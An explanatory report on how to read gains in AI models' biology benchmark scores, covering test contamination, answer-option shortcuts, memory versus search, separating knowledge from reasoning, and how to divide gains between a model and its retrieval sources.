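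Researchers can look for leaks directly when a developer publishes the training data. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the data behind the open model Olmo 3. They found exact copies of about half of one logic test. For every problem in a basic programming test, they found at least one duplicate that posed an equivalent task in different words. Developers normally remove leaked questions by looking for matching text, but no single filter the team tried caught more than 6.5% of the reworded duplicates.

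The team then trained models on duplicates of half the questions in a benchmark and tested them on both halves. On MuSR, which tests reasoning about short stories, scores rose by about 20 points on both halves. Scores on the unseen half still rose by 10–11 points when reworded duplicates made up only about 4 in every 10,000 training examples, roughly the rate the team had estimated for real training data. Scores on related tests mostly didn't improve.

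A leaked question can therefore help with other questions from the same benchmark, so an evaluator who compares leaked questions with the rest could miss much of the score inflation. None of these tests covered biology, though, and the team found no duplicates of MuSR in Olmo 3's data. The experiment shows how much duplicates could raise a score, but not that they have raised any biology score by that much.

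For a benchmark question about the 9:7 ratio in peas, a reworded duplicate might be a forum post that works through the same ratio in eggplants. A model has learnt some genetics from the post if it learnt the method, but not if it only memorised the ratio.

### Guessing from the answer options

A model can also answer some questions correctly without reading them if the answer options give clues. *Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien and colleagues, reports that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, a four-option biology test where chance is 25%. This may be because question writers add qualifications to the correct answer so that nobody can dispute it.

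The team gave three models the answer options without the questions, and each scored between 50% and 55%. All three picked the correct answer on 405 of the 1,273 questions. If they had guessed independently at random among four options, all three would have been right on about 20 (1,273 / 64). The team removed those 405 questions to make a more robust version with 868.

For the version that never shows the options together, the team adjusted for each answer's length and dropped 197 questions that make no sense without the full list, such as those with "both A and C" as an option. This left 1,076 questions.

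The model trained on unfiltered text scored 73.3% on the 405 removed questions and 43.2% on the rest. The model trained with the strictest filter, which excluded text about dangerous biology, scored 49.1% and 34.7%. The gap was 24 points on the removed questions and less than 9 on the rest. If the removed questions had tested only the ability to spot a long answer, the two models should have scored about the same on them. Biological knowledge evidently helped too, perhaps because only one option stated something true.

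In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) try to separate these cases by asking models to choose an answer from the options alone and then guess the question. If the models choose correctly and reconstruct the question, they have probably used knowledge of the subject. The researchers count a shortcut only when the models choose correctly but reconstruct the wrong question. By this standard, O'Brien and colleagues probably discarded some sound questions along with the flawed ones.

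The problem extends beyond WMDP-Bio. The GPQA team took steps to avoid such clues, but *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that a model trained to answer from the options alone scored 34% on SuperGPQA, a later expansion of GPQA written with AI help. Random guessing would score 10%.

A shortcut distorts the trend between model generations only if newer models use it more effectively. On WMDP-Bio, better use of shortcuts could raise a model's score from 25% to 46% without the model knowing any more biology. Shortcuts are a weaker explanation for the virology results, since GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same on SecureBio's revised test. They can't explain gains on open-answer tests such as LABBench2.

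### When search scores reflect memory

Even without a leak, some apparent search skill may be memory. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), by Fan and colleagues, examines this using questions about news, films, video games, sports, software flaws and earthquakes. It isn't a biology test, so its figures don't apply directly to biology.

The team started with BrowseComp, an older benchmark whose questions are meant to require long web searches. One model, with no tools, answered 44.5% of the questions correctly in at least one of four attempts. The team then removed every document that supported the right answer from a collection and let six models search the rest. They averaged 6.2%, compared with 26.1% without search. The useless results had led the models away from answers they could have given from memory, much as unrelated documents lowered scores in the medical tests by Nourbakhsh and colleagues.

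For the new benchmark, people wrote 335 questions that each depend on a fact published within the previous 90 days. They left out widely reported events, which models might learn about quickly. Every model scored below 2% without search. With search, the 11 models scored 14 to 36 points lower than on BrowseComp. The new questions were about as hard for people as BrowseComp's, since people solved 31% of the new ones and 30% of BrowseComp's.

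Memory also affected the rankings. GLM 5.1 scored higher than DeepSeek v3.2 on BrowseComp (68.0% to 51.4%) but lower on the new questions (33.9% to 37.6%).

Fan and colleagues distinguish this kind of memory from contamination, because a model can know an old fact without having seen the test. But memory could still mislead anyone testing whether better sources improved biology answers. If a newer model remembers more papers, it will probably score higher with the same search tool and the same library, and the open-book score alone won't show that the gain came from memory.

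### Ways to prevent or detect leaks

| Remedy | What it helps with | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Private questions | Copies on the public web | Questions that reach a developer during testing |
| Questions newer than the training data | Answers the model has memorised | Established knowledge, and leaks after publication |
| Blocked sites | Known copies of the test | Copies on other sites |
| Date filters | Pages posted after the test's release | Undated pages and earlier copies of the source material |
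| Logged sources | Finding leaks after a test | Leaks into training data |

Keeping the questions private is the most direct protection, but then outsiders can't check the answer key for errors. Evaluators also have to send the questions to the developer's servers unless they can run the model themselves. And if the developer wrote the questions, its training data may contain very similar ones.

New questions protect against memorised answers only for a while. *EvoBrowseComp* (2026) describes an automated system that replaces old questions with ones based on recent facts. The models tested scored below 50% with web tools and below 11% without. A biology version could draw on papers from the past three months, much as FutureHouse wrote 101 new questions to check PaperQA2. It would test how well a model finds and reads new results, but would be a poor way to check whether it understands Mendelian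 inheritance. Evaluators would also have to run older models on each new set.

Some benchmarks include a canary string, a distinctive piece of text that lets developers find copies of the benchmark and exclude them from training data. Han and colleagues found that people had removed these strings from copies of GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. Leaked questions are also hard to detect. Balepur and colleagues' best automated web check agreed with human checkers on only 71% of items, mostly because it missed copies that the human checkers had found.

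With logs, an evaluator can remove affected questions or rerun them with the leaking page blocked. But for commercial agents, Wang and colleagues could see only the final answers, summaries and lists of visited pages. They recommend giving every agent the same isolated collection of documents. This makes comparisons fairer, but as the PubMedQA result shows, evaluators still have to check whether the collection contains the answers.

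### How much of the biology gains leaks could explain

Leaks found through search can't explain gains on tests without search. In *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, Justen (2025) evaluated 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025, running each ten times on eight biology benchmarks. According to Justen's online summary, the best score more than quadrupled on a text-only version of the virology test. It more than doubled on GPQA's biology questions and on LAB-Bench's cloning and protocol questions. Without any tools, the best models beat the reported expert scores on the virology, GPQA biology and cloning questions.

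In open-book tests, leaks had a small measured effect on the hardest questions and a larger one on old medical exams. The detector used by Wang and colleagues missed some leaks, but it would have had to miss many more to explain most of the gain on MedXpertQA. Neither audit covered LABBench2, so nobody has measured how much leaks contributed to models' average gain of 19 points there with tools and more reasoning effort.

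Leaks into training data could explain more without anyone noticing. If a model memorised a share s of the questions and otherwise answered 39% correctly, as GPT-4 did on GPQA, its score would be

0.39 + s × 0.61.

To reach GPT-5.2's 92%, s would have to be 87%, or about 172 of the 198 Diamond questions. That is technically possible for a small public test, but it wouldn't explain gains on material that was never public, such as GPT-Rosalind's 7.4-point gain on a test OpenAI wrote from proprietary data.

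The 10–11-point gain that Spiesberger and colleagues produced with reworded duplicates is a more realistic guide to how much score inflation might go undetected, although it comes from a reasoning test outside biology. An effect of that size would account for only about a fifth of the 53-point rise on GPQA, but for all of a three-point gain, such as GPT-6.2 Astra's improvement over GPT-6 Astra on the virology test.

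## How can better reasoning be told apart from more knowledge?

An evaluator can give a model the facts it needs and see whether it still fails. Few biology tests do this, so most of the evidence is indirect. The best indirect evidence comes from GeneBench-Pro, a set of data-analysis problems whose answers are not in any earlier study. GPT-5.6 Sol solved more than twice as many of them as GPT-5.5 while writing slightly less. Several other results that look like better reasoning could equally come from wider knowledge.

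### Supplying the facts

For testing purposes, an error counts as a lack of knowledge if supplying a missing fact fixes it, and as a failure of reasoning if it persists once the model has every fact it needs. For example, a model may get the question about what share of the DNA is bound at 60 nanomolar of free protein wrong on its own, but correctly answer 75% when given the dissociation constant of 20 nanomolar. That model lacked knowledge. If it still gets the share wrong when it has both the constant and the equation, its reasoning failed.

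The same test works for a whole benchmark. Let u be a model's score unaided and f its score with the facts supplied, both in percent. Then

100 − u = (f − u) + (100 − f),

where f − u counts the errors that come from missing knowledge and 100 − f counts the errors of reasoning. Suppose an older model scores 40% unaided and 70% with the facts, while a newer one scores 60% and 75% (invented figures). Knowledge errors fell from 30 points to 15 and reasoning errors from 30 to 25, so 15 points of the 20-point gain came from knowledge.

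The definition needs a limit on what counts as a fact. An evaluator could correct almost any mistake on the flower question with the hint "merge the last three classes", but the evaluator would then be doing the reasoning for the model. A fact should be something the author of a reference book could include without having seen the question.

Even then, knowing which fact matters is part of expertise. Suppose the flower question names two real genes without giving their positions. An expert would check whether they sit close together on one chromosome, while a novice would multiply 3/4 by 3/4. If the evaluator supplies the positions, the novice gets the missing fact and a strong hint that position matters. Under the definition, the whole improvement then counts as knowledge, although the novice had also failed to think of checking them.

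This is a fair objection, but evaluators can separately measure a model's ability to choose the relevant facts. They can supply the genes' positions along with a dozen irrelevant details, such as the genes' lengths, and see how far the score falls compared with supplying the positions alone. (LABBench2 does something similar when it supplies a figure, the whole paper or neither.) They can also ask for the general rule in a separate question. If a model correctly explains that neighbouring genes tend to be inherited together but multiplies the fractions anyway, the error is better counted as a failure of reasoning, because the model had the knowledge and didn't use it.

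### Checking whether the answer was there to be learned

Researchers usually can't tell whether a model saw a fact in training. Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026), in *NanoKnow*, could check because they studied nanochat, a family of small models pretrained on a public corpus of 97 million educational web pages. They took general-knowledge questions from two older tests, Natural Questions and SQuAD, and searched the corpus for each answer. A program looked for the answer's exact wording in the top 100 pages the search returned, and a language model then judged whether the surrounding text answered the question. The corpus contained the answers to 66% of the Natural Questions set and 71% of SQuAD.

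On questions whose answers the search did not find in the corpus, a nanochat model with 1.9 billion parameters scored only 0.8% and 1.5% on the two sets. But models did not always learn answers that were in the corpus. On those questions, the smallest models, with about 0.6 billion parameters, scored below 2% from memory, while the largest, with 2.2 billion, scored up to 28%. The larger models were more than twice as accurate when the answer was found on more than 50 pages as when it was found on five or fewer. Adding one paper to a large corpus may therefore add very little to what a model can recall.

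The experiment also exposes two weaknesses in the definition of knowledge. On SQuAD questions with answers in the corpus, one of the largest models scored 22.8% from memory. It scored 58.7% when given a passage from the training data that contained the answer, and 77.9% when given the passage for which the question was written. Both passages supplied the fact, but the second raised the score by 19 points more. Comparing two generations of models therefore requires giving both the same text.

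The second weakness is that the definition may wrongly count some errors as reasoning errors when the model was given the fact but lacked background knowledge. With the better passage for every question, the model scored 77.9% on questions whose answers were also in its training data and 73.7% on the rest. Some of the rest may have been harder, but Gu and colleagues conclude that stored knowledge complements supplied text. That makes sense, because a reader who knows the subject understands a passage more easily.

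### Sorting biomedical questions by what they demand

Where nobody has run such a test, researchers can at least sort questions by whether they mainly test reasoning or knowledge. Thapa, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models*, did this for 11 biomedical benchmarks, including MedQA, MedMCQA and the biology and health questions in GPQA. They trained PubMedBERT, a small language model for biomedical text, to predict the labels that expert writers had given the questions in MedXpertQA, then applied it to the other benchmarks. It classified 32.8% of all the questions as reasoning-heavy.

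The classifier matched the original labels on 81 of 100 test questions. A medical expert who labelled the same questions matched 79, so the classifier did about as well as a person on a task where people disagree. On 100 questions from the other benchmarks, the classifier and the expert agreed with each other on 85.

That makes the 32.8% estimate quite uncertain. The classifier had labeled half of those 100 questions reasoning-heavy. If all 15 disagreements were in that half, the expert's labels would imply a reasoning share of about 23%; if all 15 were in the other half, it would be about 53%. Question length also explains much of the sorting, since a program using only word counts matched 72% of the labels.

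The labels describe what a question seems to require, and a question can require both knowledge and reasoning. In one reasoning-heavy example, a mechanic repairing a tractor becomes short of breath, with sweating, wheezing and small pupils. The solver must infer that he has absorbed a pesticide, then recall the treatment. If an evaluator told the solver that organophosphate pesticides cause these symptoms and that atropine counters them, very little reasoning would remain.

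Every general model that Thapa and colleagues tested scored lower on the reasoning-heavy questions:

| Model | Knowledge-heavy | Reasoning-heavy |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 77.0% | 68.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75.3% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4o | 73.0% | 58.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.7% | 58.9% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 8B (medical) | 56.9% | 44.8% |

The most useful comparison is between two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o4-mini, because OpenAI trained only o4-mini to reason at length before answering. o4-mini scored 4.0 points higher on the knowledge-heavy questions and 10.4 points higher on the reasoning-heavy ones. Weighted by each group's share of the questions, those gains add 0.672 × 4.0 = 2.7 points and 0.328 × 10.4 = 3.4 points to the overall score. The reasoning-heavy questions, about a third of the total, therefore account for more than half of the overall gain. This pattern would be expected from better reasoning,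 although the two models differ in other ways and the benchmarks are public.

A second result makes the labels harder to trust. When Thapa and colleagues told Llama 3.1 8B to reason step by step instead of choosing an option immediately, its score rose by 8.5 points on the knowledge-heavy questions and 4.7 on the reasoning-heavy ones. The instruction added no facts, but writing down related facts may have helped the model recall more of what it already knew. A gain on questions labelled "knowledge" therefore doesn't prove that a model has learned more.

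The team also made models start their answers with a wrong guess and a line telling them to reconsider. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 36.0% to 18.7% on the reasoning-heavy questions, while o4-mini's score hardly changed. Llama had the same facts in its weights both times, so missing knowledge can't explain the drop. Newer models may score higher partly because they are better at abandoning a wrong first answer, though the test could also measure how easily a model goes along with a suggestion.

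Researchers can also grade the steps a model writes out. *Knowledge or Reasoning?*, a 2025 paper by Juncheng Wu and colleagues, proposes two measures. The Knowledge Index measures how many of the facts in the steps are correct. Information Gain measures how much each step reduces uncertainty about the right answer. For example, a step that raises the probability of the right answer from 25% to 50% has a gain of log₂(0.50/0.25) = 1 bit. On the flower question, "peas have seven pairs of chromosomes" would score well for knowledge but have almost no information gain, because it doesn't bring the solver closer to 9:7. Both measures depend on the written steps, which may not show how the model reached its answer.

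### GeneBench-Pro

*GeneBench-Pro* (2026) describes 129 problems in genetics and related fields that Li and Ho built at OpenAI. Each problem gives the model data files, a short account of the experiment and a quantity to estimate. The model can run code but can't use the internet, and it passes only if every number it returns is close enough to the correct one. Li and Ho simulated all the data, so they know what caused each pattern. The experiments never took place, so no earlier study can contain the answers.

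One problem concerns an invented gene, DRX1. A child can inherit the disease only if both parents carry a faulty copy. The model must estimate how likely a person of African ancestry is to be a carrier despite a negative test, and then the risk that the person's child with a partner from a given list will be affected. The instructions supply the rule that a quarter of two carriers' children are affected. The published answers put the person's remaining risk at 0.0396 and imply that about 28% of the potential partners are carriers, so the last step is easy:

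0.0396 × 0.28 × 1/4 = 0.0028.

The hard part is getting the first two numbers. Some measurements look like a missing piece of DRX1 but come from similar DNA elsewhere, so the model has to exclude them. The test misses more carriers in some groups than in others, and the model has to use a file of control samples to work out how many it misses in each. Only some of the potential partners took the test, and those who did are not typical of the whole list. A model that overlooks any one of these gets the wrong answer. Problems in the benchmark contain 3 to 13 such decisions, with a median of 6.

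Li and Ho report that weaker models often notice a problem in the data but don't change their analysis enough. In one task, models use measurements of six fragments of a protein to estimate how a genetic variant affects the amount of that protein. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both threw out four faulty calibration runs. GPT-5.5 then averaged all six fragments, while GPT-5.6 Sol checked how each fragment responded to the variant and left out two that disagreed with the others. Introductory statistics courses cover averages and outliers, so GPT-5.5 almost certainly knew enough to do the same. However, Li and Ho selected this example, and it relies on the models' own accounts of what they did.

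GeneBench-Pro still requires knowledge. Lex Flagel, an outside reviewer quoted by OpenAI, said that the problems required knowledge of the subject, such as the typical chemical damage in ancient DNA, and of the right analytical tools, and that they also contained discrepancies in the data. A model without internet access must already have that knowledge. Flagel thought that most of the agents failed on the discrepancies, which suggests that knowledge was not the main obstacle.

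### What reasoning effort changes

The table shows the percentage of GeneBench-Pro problems that each model solved at each reasoning-effort setting, averaged over repeated attempts.

| Model | None | Low | Medium | High | Extra high | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.4 | 3.5 | 4.9 | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.9 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 7.0 | 8.9 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 5.9 | 9.3 | 12.0 | – |
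| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.8 | 2.3 | 4.7 | 8.0 | 10.8 | 16.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.0 | 6.5 | 13.6 | 16.2 | 18.8 | 23.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.7 | 14.4 | 22.5 | 24.4 | 26.8 | 28.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | 4.3 | 4.3 | 9.0 | 10.1 | 16.0 |

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.7% with no reasoning and 28.7% with maximum reasoning. Its weights, and therefore its stored facts, were the same at every setting, and it had no search tool, so the 25-point gain must come from what it did with the facts and data it had. That includes running more checks on the data and perhaps recalling more facts, as Llama may have done when told to work step by step. Moving from no reasoning to the medium setting accounted for 18.8 points of the gain.

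This shows that working through these problems matters, but not that newer models do it better. Testing that requires comparing models from different generations that use similar numbers of tokens. At the extra-high setting, GPT-5.5 solved 12.0% of the problems with an average of 28,700 tokens per attempt, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 26.8% with 25,700. Longer reasoning didn't make up for the difference between generations, since GPT-5.2 solved only 4.9% with 52,000 tokens, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14.4% with 5,600.

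GPT-5.6 Sol led GPT-5.5 by 14.8 points at the extra-high reasoning setting, but by only 2.9 points with reasoning switched off. If the gain had come mainly from more stored facts, the lead might have been large without reasoning too, because the facts would still have been in the model's weights. But a problem with six dependent decisions is nearly impossible to solve without working through the steps, so extra knowledge was unlikely to raise the score much with reasoning off.

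GPT-5.2's 4.9% on the new version of GeneBench is a better starting point for this comparison than GPT-5's score on the original. Scores on the two versions aren't comparable, because the new one kept only 46 of the original 103 problems without a major redesign and added 29 new ones.

OpenAI used its own frontier models to make the problems harder during development, and it suspected that this might put GPT models at a disadvantage against competitors. This method could also exaggerate progress among GPT models. If OpenAI used the older models in the table, it may have ended up with problems that those models in particular failed, which would leave more room for a new model to improve.

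Outside specialists reviewed 82 of the problems. On those, GPT-5.5 scored 9.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 25.7%, so the gain doesn't depend on the unreviewed problems. OpenAI has given 50 problems to Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, for independent testing, but all the scores here come from OpenAI's own runs.

### Solving a problem once in five attempts

Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude’s bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (2026) introduced a test that uses real data. According to Vals AI, an outside evaluator, Anthropic removed labels such as a sample's origin from biological datasets, and the model has to recover this information by analysing the data. The model can write code and query biological databases. Up to five experts attempted each task, and Anthropic called a task human-solvable if at least one succeeded.

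On the human-solvable tasks, Claude Mythos Preview scored 82.6% and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 36.8%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new benchmark claims Claude can match human experts in bioinformatics*. On the 23 tasks that no expert solved, the two models scored 29.6% and 5.2%, respectively. Anthropic acknowledges that some of those 23 may be impossible.

These scores can't separate reasoning from knowledge. Anthropic's Haiku models are small, so Mythos Preview probably stores far more facts than Haiku as well as reasoning better. Database access reduces the advantage of memorized facts, but choosing the right database and query still takes knowledge. The harness that Vals AI describes also counts a refusal by a biology filter as a failure.

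The pattern of repeated attempts is more informative. Anthropic found that successes on the hardest tasks often came in only one or two of five attempts. Mythos Preview's 29.6% score corresponds to 34 successes in 115 attempts, five at each of 23 tasks. Those successes could come from about seven tasks that the model solved nearly every time, or from all 23 tasks with one or two successes each. Someone who needs a reliable answer would much prefer the first case, but the average score is the same in both.

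If a model solves a task in only one of five attempts, it must usually have had access to the necessary facts, either in its weights or in a database. Its four failures then come from how it searched, what it chose to check or how it interpreted the results, so more knowledge would do little to fix them.

The exception is a lucky guess. Suppose a model must name the tissue a sample came from, and ten tissues are plausible. If it guesses at random, it has a 41% chance of being right at least once in five attempts (1 − 0.9⁵). To rule out luck, an evaluator would have to check whether the model found evidence in its successful attempts that it missed in the failed ones.

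### Comparing models of the same size

A larger model can store more facts, so one way to limit the role of knowledge is to compare model generations of equal size. *AssayBench* (De Brouwer, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) does this with models of about 8 billion parameters from Alibaba's Qwen family. The benchmark, made at the biotechnology company Genentech, uses 1,920 entries drawn from CRISPR screens. In a typical screen, researchers switch off thousands of genes, one per cell, and see which ones change a property of the cells, such as resistance to a cancer drug. The model is given a description of the experiment and must list the 100 genes most likely to have had an effect. A score of 0 is no better than a random list, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

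Scores generally rose from one generation of Qwen models to the next, which De Brouwer and colleagues suggest may reflect a better understanding of biology. Each isolated fact takes up space in a model's weights, whereas one general method can cover many cases. If an 8-billion-parameter model has little space left for facts, a newer model of the same size should improve mainly by learning better methods.

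They are right to be unsure of this explanation. The relevant facts about CRISPR screens may fit easily into 8 billion parameters, in which case the older models hadn't learned them. The newer models' training data may also have covered the subject better. So the comparison rules out a larger model as the cause, but it can't distinguish better reasoning from better sources.

Gemini 3 Pro also did better on screens from highly cited papers, which suggests memory because other texts are more likely to discuss those screens. On 19 screens published after September 2025, its score fell from 0.157 to 0.111, and GPT-5.4's fell from 0.147 to 0.098. These drops may not be due to memorisation of the older screens, because a much simpler method fell by a similar proportion, from 0.133 to 0.089. That method lists the genes that most often had an effect in earlier screens of the same type, so it can't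 have memorised the test screens' results. The newest screens were probably harder to predict for other reasons. Most of them measure signals inside the cell, while many older ones measure growth or survival, for which the same genes matter repeatedly.

The simple method came close to GPT-5.4 using no information about the experiment except its type. A newer model could therefore score considerably higher by learning which genes often matter, without reasoning any better about the particular cells and drug.

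### Which gains show better reasoning?

The improvement on GeneBench-Pro from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol is the strongest evidence of better reasoning. Neither model could look anything up, no earlier study contained the answers because the data were simulated, and the newer model used slightly fewer tokens. The larger gain on reasoning-heavy medical questions from GPT-4o to o4-mini is weaker evidence of better reasoning, because the labels are rough and the models could have seen the questions.

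Wider knowledge explains the Qwen results as well as better reasoning does, and it probably explains a good part of the difference between Haiku 4.5 and Mythos Preview. It may also explain much of the rise in scores on ordinary biomedical benchmarks, since about two-thirds of their questions seem to depend mainly on recall.

Even the GeneBench-Pro result may partly reflect knowledge, because GPT-5.6 Sol may know more about statistical methods and common faults in genetic data. OpenAI could test this by giving GPT-5.5 a handbook that covers every method and fault in the benchmark but doesn't match them to specific problems. If GPT-5.5 still solved only about 12% of the problems, missing knowledge of that kind would not explain the gain. If it solved about 27%, most of the apparent improvement in reasoning would be due to knowledge that a good reference book can supply.

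## How should an evaluator divide a gain between the model and its sources?

An evaluator can test an old and a new model on the same questions, with and without sources. Comparing the scores shows how much the new model and the sources each add alone, and how much they add together. But if either change alone is enough to correct some answers, the scores don't determine how to divide that part of the gain between them.

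### Four conditions for two models

Both models answer every question in four conditions. First they work closed-book. Then they search an open collection, such as a saved copy of part of the web, and after that only the expert material in that collection. Finally, the evaluator gives them the correct passage. Prompts, reasoning effort, number of attempts and marking stay the same in all four. The scores below are invented.

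| Condition | Old model | New model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 50% | 70% | 20 |
| Open search | 62% | 74% | 12 |
| Expert-only search | 64% | 75% | 11 |
| Correct passage supplied | 78% | 86% | 8 |

The 20-point closed-book gain must come from the model, since neither version had any sources. The new model may know more, reason better or have memorised leaked questions. Open search adds 12 points for the old model and 4 for the new one. Restricting the sources to expert material adds another 2 points for the old model and 1 for the new one.

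Both models score higher when given the correct passage than with open search, by 16 and 12 points, so failed searches lower their scores by roughly those amounts. Even with the correct passage, they get 22% and 14% of the questions wrong. By the method described earlier, the closed-book gain therefore consists of 12 points from knowledge and 8 from reasoning.

The expert-only condition isolates the effect of restricting sources only if the expert collection is part of the open one and the same software searches both. If the evaluator compared a commercial web search with PubMed's own search page, both the collection and the software would change.

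The choice of expert collection matters too, so a score for "expert sources" means little unless the evaluator names the collection. *Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Xiong et al., 2024) tested GPT-3.5 with several collections in turn. Textbooks worked best for the medical questions in MMLU, and StatPearls, a clinical reference work, worked best for MedQA. Neither helped much with PubMedQA or BioASQ, where PubMed was almost the only collection that helped.

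Few biology benchmarks come with the correct passage. Only two of the eight biomedical benchmarks in *BioHarness* (2026), PubMedQA and BioASQ, supplied one. An easier substitute is to make sure that the right papers are in the collection. Meta did this for its *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), running four models on LitQA2 with no sources and then with PaperQA2 loaded with every paper the questions came from. Any errors that remained with the papers loaded had to come from choosing or reading passages. Meta warns that good tools can mask differences between models, which is one reason to test the models without sources as well.

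With a supplied passage, the evaluator can also calculate how much of its benefit the search delivers:

share recovered = (open search − closed-book) / (passage supplied − closed-book).

The old model recovers 12/28, or 43%, and the new one 4/16, or 25%. The rate could fall even if the search tool is no worse, because the new model already knows many of the easily found facts, and the questions it still misses may be the ones whose passages are hardest to find. Deka and Singh (2026), in *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts*, introduced a measure with a similar purpose for checking biomedical claims. They found that PubMed helped with claims close to its own contents but could distract models on broader public-health claims.

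### Two ways to divide 24 points

Suppose a company replaces the old closed-book model with the new model plus open search, and the score rises from 50% to 74%. If we change the model first, the score rises to 70% and then to 74% when we add search, so the model contributes 20 points and search contributes 4. If we add search first, the score rises to 62% and then to 74%, so each contributes 12 points. Averaging the two orders gives 16 points to the model and 8 to search.

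The orders disagree because the combined gain is smaller than the sum of the separate gains. The difference is the interaction:

interaction = 74 − 70 − 62 + 50 = −8.

Suppose a test has 100 questions and neither change ever spoils a correct answer. The new model alone fixes 20 questions, retrieval alone fixes 12, and together they fix 24, of which 12 need the new model, 4 need retrieval, and 8 can be fixed by either. The binding constant could be one of those 8, if the new model has memorised the number and the old one can look it up. Adding the changes one at a time credits all 8 to whichever comes first, and averaging the two orders divides them equally. Nothing in the scores makes one of these choices correct.

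The most useful figure depends on the decision. A laboratory considering whether to connect its model to a library should expect a gain of 12 points if it has the old model and 4 if it has already switched to the new one. Someone describing past progress can reasonably use the average, provided that they also report the interaction.

An interaction can be much larger than this. *ClawsBench* (2026) tested two additions to the harness for office tasks, called "skills" and "meta". For Gemini 3.1 Pro, skills alone raised the success rate by 47 points and meta alone by 54, but the interaction was −51 points. Adding skills to a system that already had meta therefore lowered the success rate by about 4 points. The paper attributes this to a ceiling on how many tasks the model could do at all.

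Even the size of the interaction depends on the scale used to measure it. In the invented example, adding the two separate gains predicts 82%, which is 8 points above the actual score. If each change instead multiplies the odds of a correct answer, retrieval raises the odds from 1 to 62/38 = 1.63, and the new model raises them from 1 to 70/30 = 2.33. Together they predict odds of 3.81, or 79%, which is only 5 points above the actual score. Some of the apparent overlap may therefore reflect the difficulty of gaining points near the top of a percentage scale.

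With more than two changes, an evaluator can still average each change's contribution over every order in which the changes could be made. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) applies it to five components of an agent's instructions, which required testing all 2⁵ = 32 combinations. Separating the contributions of the model, the search software and the collection this way would require testing 2³ = 8 combinations.

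### Grids from published tests

Published results seldom include all the runs needed to divide a gain. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) does vary the model and the surrounding software independently on one set of tasks, and notes that researchers rarely measure how much each contributes to a gain. However, a few published scores form a complete two-by-two grid.

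The most recent grid in biology comes from Laurent and colleagues' LABBench2 averages for Claude Opus 4.5 and its successor, Claude Opus 4.6. *Reward-RAG* (2024) contains an older grid, which repeats Xiong and colleagues' results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Both GPT models answered five sets of medical questions with and without retrieval from one fixed collection.

A third example comes from fusion physics. In *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications*, Radha, Meyerhofer and colleagues (2026) had specialists write 250 questions about compressing fuel until it fuses. They compared Gemma 4, a small model, with GPT-5.4. Because the two models come from different companies, this grid illustrates the method but doesn't show how much one series of models improved.

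In the table, the last two columns before the interaction average the two orders.

| Test and models | First model alone | First model with retrieval | Second model alone | Second model with retrieval | Model's part | Retrieval's part | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LABBench2, Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | 32.5 | 47.1 | 34.9 | 51.9 | 3.6 | 15.8 | +2.4 |
| Three medical exam sets, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 64.4 | 66.7 | 81.0 | 78.9 | 14.4 | 0.1 | −4.5 |
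| PubMedQA and BioASQ, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 55.2 | 78.9 | 62.0 | 81.6 | 4.8 | 21.7 | −4.1 |
| Fusion physics, Gemma 4 and GPT-5.4 | 34.7 | 48.5 | 63.2 | 63.9 | 22.0 | 7.2 | −13.1 |

On LABBench2, most of the combined gain comes from the "with retrieval" condition, whether it or the newer model is added first, but that condition also included code tools and higher reasoning effort. The interaction is positive at 2.4 points, which would mean that the newer model used the tools better, but it is too small to rely on.

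The two medical rows use the same pair of models and the same collection, yet they give opposite answers. The model accounts for almost the whole gain on exam questions, where retrieval helped GPT-3.5 by about two points and hurt GPT-4 by about the same amount. On questions based on research abstracts, retrieval accounts for more than 80% of the gain. An average over all five sets gives the model 10.6 points and retrieval 8.7, which describes neither kind of question well. (The 17.9% improvement that Xiong and colleagues report for GPT-3.5 is relative. It corresponds to 10.9 points.)

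Some of the retrieval gain on research questions may also come from the leaked PubMedQA conclusions described earlier.

The fusion grid has the largest interaction. Retrieval adds 13.8 points if we introduce it before switching from Gemma 4 to GPT-5.4, and 0.7 if we introduce it afterward. Radha and colleagues conclude that retrieval helps when it fills a gap in a model's knowledge, and that GPT-5.4 probably knew most of the relevant material. Their explanation fits these results, but GPT-5.4 still scored only 64 out of 100 with retrieval. Its remaining errors must have come from something else, such as calculation or a failure to find the right paper. A supplied-passage condition would have helped distinguish these causes.

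### Why the searchable collection must stay fixed

The live web changes between tests, and so do the commercial search engines that models use. If a company tests its old model in January and its new one in September, the new model may score higher because someone has published a clearer page or because the search engine ranks pages better.

In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) removed this problem from BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard web-search questions. They gave OpenAI's o3 each question with its answer and asked it to find supporting pages. People then spent more than 400 hours checking that the pages supported every step, and 830 of the original 1,266 questions remained. The final collection has 100,195 documents, including many misleading ones that Google returned for parts of the questions.

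Because every model searches the same documents, an evaluator can change the model or the search software separately:

| | BM25 (matches words) | Qwen3-Embedding-8B (compares meanings) |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% |
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% |

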